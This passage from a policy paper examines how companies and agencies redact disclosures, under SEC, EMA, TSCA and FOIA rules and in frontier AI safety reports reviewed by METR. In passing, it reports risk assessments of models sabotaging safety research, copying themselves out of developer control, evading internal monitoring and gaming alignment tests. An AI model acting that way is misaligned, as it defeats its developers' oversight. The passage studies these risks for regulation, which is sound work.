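The increase does not by itself prove abuse, because some companies with real secrets may previously have published them to avoid the trouble of applying. The researchers also tested whether the hidden passages mattered to investors. In filings from 2007 to April 2019, share prices adjusted more slowly to new information after a company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one. Insiders also traded significantly more shares just after the redacted filings, which they would have had little reason to do if the missing passages were trivial.

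*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) also reports, in its published abstract, that the effect on insider trading grew after 2019 but the effect on prices did not. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the evidence on prices is mixed. Even so, it is reasonable to expect companies to redact more, including some information that readers need, when they no longer have to ask permission.

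However, advance approval did not stop companies from hiding bad news. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Bao, Kim and Su describe their study of redactions that companies requested under the old system. When unusually few investors were betting against a company's shares, its requests tended to precede good results, which suggests that it was protecting a real secret. But the researchers concluded that managers made some of the other requests to conceal bad news.

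Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Survival of the most secretive*, reached a more favourable view of research-intensive companies. These companies redacted more after a bankruptcy in their industry. Those that redacted innovated more over the next three years and had a lower risk of financial distress, as one would expect if they were protecting valuable ideas. The companies studied were under unusual pressure, but frontier developers are also research-intensive and have real secrets to protect. Honest and dishonest redactions look the same on the page, so a regulator should not presume that a developer's redactions are either before reading the redacted text.

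The SEC seems to scrutinize companies that redact more closely. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that these companies tended to receive more letters from SEC staff questioning their filings, and to have longer exchanges before the staff were satisfied. An AI regulator with few staff could start with the most heavily redacted reports. It should also look at suspiciously short reports, so that companies don't benefit from omitting information instead of redacting it.

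Companies can also avoid a visible redaction by moving sensitive terms to another document. Saavedra examined a large sample of credit agreements by hand and found that they often referred to separate fee letters, which the companies kept confidential. This may violate the SEC's rules if the published contract does not show that anything is missing. A developer could likewise write that "details appear in our internal evaluation report" and never publish that report. A drafter should define a safety report to include any document it relies on for such details, so that leaving one out counts as a redaction.

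### What reviewers find when they read the claims

Under its Policy 0070, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company that wants to withhold passages on commercial grounds marks them and justifies each one in a table. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposed redaction, and the company then has seven days to agree to the decisions in writing and apply them.

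EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication, when the agency released 3,279 documents on 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, counting repeats within a document once, and the agency rejected 76% of them. The published documents had commercial redactions on 134 of about 1.3 million pages.

The agency's reasons are more informative than the total. It could give more than one reason for each of the 345 rejections.

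| Reason for rejection | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| The justification was insufficient | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| The information contained nothing innovative | 61 |
| The public interest required publication | 57 |
| The justification was irrelevant | 50 |

Half of the rejected proposals concerned information that was already public, which the companies could have found by searching. An AI law could prevent much of this by requiring developers to certify that they have searched for each fact they want to withhold. The largest group is more ambiguous, because some of those 216 passages may have been real secrets that the companies explained badly in a year when everyone was still learning the rules. The share of claims made in bad faith could therefore be much smaller than the 76% that failed.

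Congress rewrote TSCA's secrecy rules in 2016. Companies must now give reasons for most secrecy claims when they file. Within 90 days, the EPA must decide every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. By April 2025 it had decided 10,693 cases, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of those cases, denied every claim in 28%, and split its decision in 11%.

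The early results were very different. By June 2019, the EPA had fully approved 523 of 572 cases, or 91%, according to figures reproduced by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm. The agency may have become stricter, but it also changed how it counts cases. Since August 2021, it has counted most submissions covering several chemicals as several cases, so one badly argued submission can now add many denials.

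EDF, an environmental group, complained that readers could learn almost nothing from the early approvals. The EPA had given the same one-sentence reason 608 times, that the company had met the legal requirements and supported its claims. Except for claims about a chemical's identity, readers could not tell what kind of information the agency had agreed to keep secret. An AI law should therefore require the reviewer to give reasons as well. For each decision, the reviewer could state publicly what kind of information was involved, what ground the developer relied on, and why the claim succeeded or failed.

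The American and European failure rates are not directly comparable, since the EPA counts cases and the EMA counts individual redactions. Neither is a basis for predicting how many redactions in AI safety reports would fail. But both agencies rejected a large share of claims from companies that knew an official might read them. Frontier developers in California and New York face no such review, so their redactions are probably not much better justified.

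Strict review can also lead companies to write less. After the EMA's rejections, a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that it was safest to leave confidential information out of their clinical reports, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. A drug company can leave out only so much, because it needs a detailed report to get its medicine approved, but a frontier developer needs no such approval.

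### How much a sample can catch

Reading every redaction may take too long, so a reviewer might check a random sample, as the EPA does for most claims. Suppose a safety report contains 40 redactions, of which 6 are unjustified, and the reviewer checks 10. There are C(40,10) ways to choose 10 redactions from 40, or about 848 million. In C(34,10) of these, or about 131 million, all 10 come from the 34 justified redactions and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The probability of finding at least one unjustified redaction is therefore

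1 − C(34,10) / C(40,10) ≈ 1 − 0.155 ≈ 85%.

That is high for a quarter of the work, but the result depends heavily on how many unjustified redactions there are.

| Redactions checked, out of 40 | Chance of a find if 1 is unjustified | If 3 are | If 6 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 34% | 58% |
| 10 | 25% | 59% | 85% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 99% |

Checking a random sample of redactions will usually reveal a habit of overclaiming, but it can easily miss a single important redaction. If a developer improperly redacts one alarming test result and makes 39 proper redactions, a random sample of ten has a 75% chance of missing the improper one. The reviewer should therefore check every redaction that could change a reader's view of the risk, such as one covering a test result, a comparison with the company's threshold or the failure of a safeguard. A random sample of the rest is adequate.

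A sample that finds an unjustified redaction will usually miss most of the others. With 6 unjustified redactions among 40, a sample of ten contains 1.5 of them on average, so 4 or 5 usually remain outside it. The law should therefore require a review of the whole report when a sample finds an unjustified redaction. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every unjustified redaction in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in the example falls from 85% to about 56%.

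What the reviewer samples also matters. The EPA selects whole submissions and decides every claim in them. That makes sense for an agency that receives thousands of submissions, but frontier developers publish only a few reports a year. Suppose a developer spreads its 40 redactions evenly over four reports, and all 6 unjustified ones are in the report on its most dangerous model. A reviewer who picks one report at random still checks ten redactions, as before, but has only a 25% chance of picking that report. An AI regulator should sample redactions from every report, and should choose them after the developer has filed so that the developer cannot know which ones will be checked.

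### Letting old claims lapse

A redaction justified on release day may not be justified a year later. GAO found that under the old TSCA rules, the EPA had no way of determining when information no longer needed protection. Companies sometimes told the agency when this happened, but they weren't required to. Industry representatives told GAO that they could accept having to renew their claims if the deadline was at least five years away.

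The 2016 amendments limited most claims to ten years, and the first ones reached that limit on June 22, 2026. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) says an extension can last up to ten more years. If the company does not apply, the protection ends and the agency may publish the information without further notice.

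Under this arrangement, a company has to do some work to keep an old secret, so it will probably let go of the ones it no longer cares about. It is too early to know how many claims will end this way. An early list of expiring claims had 294 entries and left out claims about chemical identities (Anderson, *EPA Publishes List of TSCA CBI Claims Approaching Expiration*, 2026). Steptoe expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027 (*EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, 2026).

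The EPA has to review every request for an extension and decide within 30 days. If it is late in warning a company that a claim will expire, or in deciding on a request, the information stays secret until it acts, as EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains. Companies therefore benefit when the agency is short of staff. For claims about anything other than a chemical's identity, a company can ask the EPA to rely on the reasons the company gave ten years earlier. Those reasons may not show whether the information is still sensitive, so an AI law should require new ones.

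For chemical identities, the ten-year period starts with the first approved claim, and later filings about the same chemical do not restart it. The same rule should apply to a frontier developer that repeats a passage in the report for each new model. Otherwise, the developer could keep one secret indefinitely by releasing models often enough.

Ten years is much too long to keep part of a safety report secret. The state laws generally require developers to keep the unredacted text for only five years, so a developer could lawfully destroy a passage before its protection expired. One year would be a better limit for trade secrets. EPCRA already requires companies to renew their claims annually, at little cost. The law should also require the developer to publish the redacted passage when the claim expires, because a state that never received the original cannot release it.

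Security redactions need a different default, because if they expired automatically, a forgotten form could make public a working method for defeating a biological safeguard. They should come up for review on a fixed date but stay in place until a qualified person decides that publication is safe.

### What the checks cost

The regimes differ widely in what they spend and how long they make people wait.

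| Regime | Who decides, and when | What happened | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | The company, unless the EPA objected | About 14 challenges a year, nearly all successful | Few staff, and no end date for claims |
| TSCA since 2016 | The EPA, within 90 days, for some or all claims depending on type | 61% of cases fully approved | About $7.8 million a year, and a large backlog |
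| EPCRA | The company, unless the EPA or a petitioner objects | Roughly 270 to 300 claims a year, almost none reviewed | About $54,000 a year |
| SEC before 2019 | The SEC, before the redaction took effect | Some redactions still hid bad news | An application for every redacted contract |
| SEC since 2019 | The company, with possible SEC review later | 23% more redactions | No wait for approval |
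| EMA | The EMA, before publication | 24% of proposals accepted | Missed its 60-day target |

The TSCA figure comes from Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final TSCA Fees Rule*, which gives the EPA's estimate of the cost of all its confidentiality work under the Act in fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Even with that budget, the agency has fallen behind. Its count of pending cases does not match its other totals, but however the figures are interpreted, thousands of cases were waiting in April 2025, several times the number that arrive in an average 90 days.

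The EMA was slower still, although it contacts companies six months before their proposals are due. It blamed limited resources for missing its target of publishing within 60 days of a medicine's approval. Companies added to the delay, because 26% of their first packages and 35% of their final ones had errors they had to fix. The agency suspended the policy in 2018 and later planned to relaunch it in phases, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*. Full review produces the best evidence about redactions, but it is also the easiest design for an understaffed agency to abandon.

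Cost should be a smaller obstacle for frontier AI because there are so few reports. The EPA estimates that a complex review of an EPCRA claim takes 37 hours and costs $3,334. At that rate, checking ten redactions in a safety report would take 370 hours and cost about $33,000, and checking all 40 would take 1,480 hours and cost about $133,000. AI redactions may take longer to judge than chemical names, particularly if the reviewer needs to consult a biologist, but a large frontier developer could afford a fee covering even several times that cost.

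Finding the people is harder. One person works about 170 hours a month, so checking ten redactions within a month of release would take at least three people. If three developers released models at the same time, the office would need about nine people who understood both the technology and the law. A state could hire outside evaluators such as METR for some of this work. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims, and suggests the attorney general or an independent administrative body instead. It would be sensible for technical experts to report on what a passage contains and what harm it could do, and for an official to make the decision.

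### Which design suits a release day

A model report is due when the model is released, and testing may continue until shortly before then. If a state had to approve every redaction in advance, it would have to delay either the report or the model. Delaying the report would leave the public without information just as people started using the model, while delaying the model would make the transparency law close to a licensing system, which the three states chose not to create.

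Most redactions should therefore take effect without prior approval, as they do now, with a review soon afterwards. On release day, the developer would publish the report and its log, and send the reviewer the full text. The reviewer would check a random sample of the redactions within 30 days. If any redaction in the sample was unjustified, the developer would have to publish that passage, and the reviewer would check the rest. If the reviewer found frivolous claims, the developer could also lose the right to redact without approval for the following year. That threat would probably deter a company racing its rivals more than a fine would.

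A developer should need approval before it redacts a test result or the fact that a threshold was crossed or a safeguard failed. Such redactions should be rare, since these facts seldom reveal a dangerous method. The developer would ask for approval as soon as it decided to withhold the information, and the reviewer would have perhaps ten working days to answer. A developer that did not want to wait could publish the information.

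The law also has to cover what happens when the reviewer is late. It would be better to let the redaction take effect provisionally, and require the developer to mark it "not yet reviewed" in the published report, than to refuse or approve it automatically. Automatic refusal could allow an understaffed office to block a release or force a developer to publish something dangerous, while automatic approval would let developers benefit from the office's backlog, as companies do under TSCA. The mark would help readers judge how far to trust the redaction, and legislators could see from the number of marks whether the office had enough staff.

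Developers may object that officials could mistakenly order them to publish a real secret. TSCA has a reasonable safeguard against this. The EPA must give a company at least 30 days' notice before releasing information it has refused to protect, and the company can use that time to ask a court to block the release. An AI law should provide the same notice and chance to go to court for trade secrets and security risks, while requiring the developer to note in its public log that the reviewer has rejected the claim.

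## What redactions in AI safety reports have looked like

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have published figures on thousands of secrecy claims, but no figures on that scale exist for frontier AI. The best direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Since October 2025, METR has read the internal, unredacted versions of several Anthropic risk reports and published its opinion of them.

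In these reports Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considered, for example, whether either model might sabotage safety research or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic published it voluntarily and described it as practice for duties the company might later take on under its own safety policy.

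### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic gave METR both the original and the redacted version of the pilot report and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave publicly.
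- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on a point where METR disagreed with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that the company had not cut anything else without saying so. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that these reasons applied. METR judged that publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

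Some of the redactions still mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage, partly because it was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for this, including an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic also removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers needed to judge whether the report's conclusions applied to both.

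METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final version said that Anthropic had shared the estimate and the details with METR, but did not reveal them. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures. This was a modest gain, since readers learned that the evidence existed and that an outsider had seen it, but they still could not assess it. With a broad range for the increase in compute, readers might have learned more without rivals getting the exact number.

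The materiality criterion is also too narrow. As worded, it covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement between METR and the company. The compute estimate supported a claim that METR accepted, so it would not have counted as material, though METR reported it anyway. A law should define a material redaction more broadly, as one whose content would change an informed reader's judgement of the risk, whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

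### Five redactions and their labels

In March 2026 METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages and given its reason for each in a footnote. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, it labelled four "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons".

METR thought the intellectual property labels were appropriate overall, although one of those four passages contained no intellectual property. That passage was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also stated. METR would have labelled the remaining passage "public safety and operational security reasons". It believed that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released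 part of one passage with little disadvantage.

These are minor criticisms of a voluntary report, but they would matter more under a statute that allowed redactions only on listed grounds. The state laws protect trade secrets, not all commercially sensitive information, so a company would have to publish the passage that contained no intellectual property unless a court read "trade secret" very broadly. The incomplete safety label could also be a problem if the law held a developer to the ground in its redaction log. A rule requiring developers to release everything separable would have required Anthropic to publish part of the passage that it could have partly released. Two or three of the five redactions would have needed correction, depending on whether the problems overlapped, even though METR found no sign that Anthropic was hiding bad news.

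METR did not reject any of the five redactions outright, whereas the European Medicines Agency rejected 76% of drug companies' proposed redactions in its first year. The comparison is weak because five is a very small sample, and because METR assessed whether the redactions were reasonable, while the agency applied a legal test and could insist on publication.

### What METR learned that was never in the report

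Redacted text was only part of the nonpublic information METR had. For the March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR notes that various things Anthropic disclosed privately were not in the company's report. METR mentions some of them when explaining why it changed its mind on particular points.

One redaction concerned how closely Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic argued that the two were similar enough in training and capabilities that the new model was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed, ran its own tests, and then thought the changes might be too significant for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the new one.

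Anthropic had also scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic manual check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. Another omission likely made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the report's other experiments.

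Anthropic had never put these facts in the report, so no redaction marks showed that they were missing. METR did not review whether the company was right to leave them out. So although the redactions were checked with access to the full text, readers learned little from that check about Anthropic's choice of what to include.

A report can also be unconvincing when nothing important is redacted. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded mainly by its own tests and by the lack of public reports, after the model's release, that it had automated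 any key field. None of the problems listed in METR's summary was a redaction.

### When the withheld evidence is more worrying

The clearest example of a material redaction comes from Anthropic's next major report, the August 2026 *Risk Report*. The public version has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including a part on the limitations of that monitoring. It also refers to a "Model 2", apparently a stand-in for the name of an unreleased model. The substitution is sensible because it hides the name but still lets readers know that the company assessed the model.

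Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they wrote that examples withheld from the public led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

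In the earlier reviews, the withheld passages either supported Anthropic's case or hardly affected it. Here they weakened part of it, so a careful public reader would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of how monitoring falls short could help a person or a model evade it. But Anthropic could have published the general finding that the monitoring is weaker than it looks, as METR did, without revealing how to evade it.

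The public and private versions differed more subtly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

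METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

The uncertainty mattered because the models Anthropic had on July 15 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered this plausible, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. A disclosure law should therefore require the range of uncertainty as well as the central estimate whenever a result is close to a threshold.

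### When the company redacts the evaluator

METR's reports contain confidential information from the companies it assesses, so the companies also want a say in what it publishes. METR now opens some reports with a short statement about redactions. One example is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May after a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

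The statement answers the question about materiality for four companies, and a similar statement would help readers of any redacted report. But it covers less than the four criteria do. Readers cannot use it alone to compare how much each company removed or to judge whether the reasons were good.

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review of the August report and to veto the review's publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during the company's review, although METR made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a right of veto makes the published record harder to interpret, because the public may never learn of a review that a company has blocked.

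The heaviest redactions so far came in November, in a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

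METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers.

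The main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR thought the figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence centres on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, which varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Readers can dispute these estimates, but not the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, because Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

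Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the redacted material would strengthen the estimate.

METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works like a redaction log written by the evaluator rather than the company. Without it, readers might have assumed that the benchmark index was most of the evidence. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to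 remove.

METR asked for much more sensitive information than it had for the pilot report, including details of training and forecasts for a future model. Greater access usually produces more that a company wants to withhold, so the amount removed does not prove that Anthropic had become more secretive. The public also learned of evidence it would not otherwise have known existed.

### What the new agreements allow

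The terms for outside assessors changed while METR was working on that study. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

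Removing the veto is an improvement because a company that dislikes a conclusion can no longer block the whole report. How much it helps will depend on how companies interpret "narrow" and "confidential". Almost everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential in the ordinary sense, and a delay of a few months could hold back a finding until the model is no longer in use. An agreement should at least let the assessor disclose every redaction and delay, and state whether any of them affected the conclusions.

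Anthropic presents this access as a way around the limits on what it can publish. It argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The November study, an early test of this approach, presented the conclusions much more fully than the evidence.

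### Fitting the companies' reasons to the state laws

Anthropic gave its reasons for redactions in its own words, as a company may in a voluntary report. Drafters can compare that wording with the five grounds in the state laws to see where disputes are likely.

| Reason Anthropic gave | Closest ground in the state laws | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Public safety | Whether the passage would really help an attacker |
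| Commercially sensitive information | Trade secrets | The reason covers more than the ground does |
| Intellectual property protection | Trade secrets | Patents and copyrights are intellectual property too, but they are not secrets |
| Public safety reasons, to which METR would add operational security | Public safety, and perhaps the developer's cybersecurity | Whether the developer may rely on a ground it did not name |
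| Information that could accelerate other AI developers | Trade secrets, and perhaps public safety | Whether helping a competitor counts as a danger to the public |

The last row is the hardest to settle. A company could defend such a redaction as protecting a trade secret, since rivals would gain from the information. It could also argue that a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if careless people used it. That argument has some merit, but it could justify withholding almost any useful technical detail, so the law should subject it to the same harm pathway test as a claim about a pathogen.

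### How much weight the evidence can bear

METR has reviewed redactions in a handful of documents, nearly all from Anthropic. Anthropic invited the reviews and knew that METR would compare the redacted text with the original, so it probably took more care than a developer that expects no such check. The reviews therefore likely make the industry's redactions look better than they are, though there are too few documents to estimate by how much.

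The reviews are also only indirect evidence about redactions under SB 53. They cover risk reports that Anthropic produces under its own policy, not the frameworks and transparency reports that California requires. A company can leave an awkward topic out of a voluntary report, but if a statute requires it to cover that topic, it may redact more heavily or write more vaguely.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also doubts the reviewer, arguing that METR is too small and not independent enough for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

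Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR's embedded staff could publish without a veto. METR has also published findings that one would expect a captive reviewer to soften, including its doubts about the monitoring and its statement that most of the key evidence was missing. Dependence on access is still a serious problem, because a reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction, and readers would not find out. From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor with a legal right to the originals. Such an auditor would have less reason to worry about losing access, although the company would still be its client.

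Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that public evidence would still be needed even with a fully independent reviewer. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies make no such claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developers. They cannot easily tell, for example, whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is safe or because training taught it to game them. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop proper standards if it must rely on judgements whose basis is hidden.

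The November study supports this argument. Evidence with several plausible interpretations most needs more readers, and Anthropic's redactions restricted that evidence to the company and one small team. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full version. Legislators could then bring in experts Anthropic had not chosen, without publishing anything that would help its rivals.

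## How exemptions are gamed and how to detect it

METR's reviews cover companies that invited an outsider to read the originals, but a drafter also has to plan for a developer that expects nobody to read them. FOIA is the best guide to how such a developer might behave, because federal agencies have spent sixty years deciding which of their own records to withhold.

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to serve others has interests of their own. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply this idea to organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, for example in lending or hiring. They argue that these organisations can invoke trade secrecy to hide bias or poor work, and that regulators should not take such claims at face value even though some are true. A frontier developer reporting on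 its own model has a similar conflict of interest.

### Claiming too much

FOIA's Exemption 5 protects internal government deliberations, including drafts, so that officials can give frank advice before a decision. But almost any internal email can be described as deliberation, and the agency that applies the exemption is often the one the email would embarrass. Nate Jones, formerly of the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that campaigns for open records, calls it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, according to POGO's *The Most Abused FOIA Exemption Still Needs to Be Reined In*. In *The Next FOIA Fight* (2014), a post on its blog Unredacted, the Archive complained that use of the exemption had soared over the previous two years. Agencies cited the protection for deliberations a record 81,752 times in one year, five years after President Obama had told them to use it less,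 according to an Associated Press count in Peninsula Clarion's *Current administration consistently denies Freedom of Information Act requests*.

Exemption 5 is no longer among the most cited. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) puts it at 6% of all citations in the 2025 fiscal year. The two privacy exemptions made up 61%, the exemption for law enforcement techniques 23%, and the exemption for commercial information less than 1%. These shares are little help in detecting abuse because the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, so the totals largely reflect the kinds of record that department holds.

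Appeals are better evidence. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Department of Justice upheld its staff's decisions in 1,291 appeals and reversed or sent back all or part of them in 513, or 28% of the 1,804. The year before, the share was 23%. Across the government, agencies backed down in more than a third of appeals in 2017, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Sets New Gov’t Record For Censoring, Withholding Files Under FOIA*.

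These rates probably overstate how often agencies are wrong, since people tend to appeal the refusals that look weakest. Some of the cases sent back also needed a better search for records rather than a smaller redaction. But agencies withheld something in about 669,000 requests in the 2025 fiscal year and received 32,059 appeals, so requesters challenged fewer than 5% of these decisions even if every appeal concerned withheld material. If just one in twenty of the unchallenged decisions were wrong, those mistakes would outnumber successful appeals by more than three to one, assuming appeals succeeded at the Justice Department's 28% rate.

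Agencies sometimes reveal by accident that they have overclaimed an exemption. PBS's *Obama administration sets new record withholding FOIA requests* describes emails from the National Archives about who paid for Michelle Obama's dresses. Staff blacked out the sentence "We live in constant fear of upsetting the WH (White House)" under an exemption for personal privacy, but left it visible on a later page.

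The state AI laws have no exemption for internal deliberations. A developer that wanted to hide its safety team's objections to a release would have to call them a trade secret or a danger to the public, or leave them out. Such a developer would probably redact results and disagreements more heavily than methods, and an outsider could see this from the headings and sentences around each cut. A redacted fact may also appear in a blog post or an earlier report. A reviewer can search for such duplicates with little effort, in addition to checking a random sample.

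### Stretching a ground, then moving to another

Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In *Crooker v. ATF* (1981), the D.C. Circuit read these words to protect both trivial internal paperwork, which lawyers came to call "Low 2", and internal records whose release would significantly risk helping people get around the law, which they called "High 2". Three other appeals courts adopted this reading, and agencies used High 2 to withhold records that had little to do with personnel, such as the nesting sites of endangered birds.

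The Supreme Court ended High 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, a community activist, lived near a naval weapons store in Puget Sound and wanted maps showing how far an explosion there might reach. The Navy argued that the maps would help an attacker choose a target. The Court accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy but held that Exemption 2 covers only employee relations and human resources. It pointed agencies to other exemptions and said they could ask Congress for a new one, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*.

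The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of "High 2" exemption* reports that, after the government lost that exemption, Justice Department guidance advised agencies to consider the law enforcement exemptions and to read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include preventing future crimes. In December 2011, Congress let the Defense Department withhold information about the security of critical infrastructure. The Navy never released the maps Milner had requested, and he settled for some other documents and more than $75,000 in legal fees.

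Agency citations of Exemption 2 fell from 79,544 in 2009 to 24,440 in 2011. This decline alone doesn't show that the government became more open, because agencies may have moved some of the old claims to other exemptions. Nobody has shown how many they moved. The ruling may not explain the whole decline either, since it came almost halfway through the 2011 fiscal year. In the 2025 fiscal year, Exemption 2 accounted for 0.11% of citations.

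Readers are not always worse off when officials move to another ground for withholding information. The new defence statute requires officials to weigh the danger of disclosure against the public interest and to publish each decision to withhold. Officials weighed the two in Milner's case and still refused disclosure. But when Milner made another request, the Navy released more than he expected, and he thought the statute was better than High 2.

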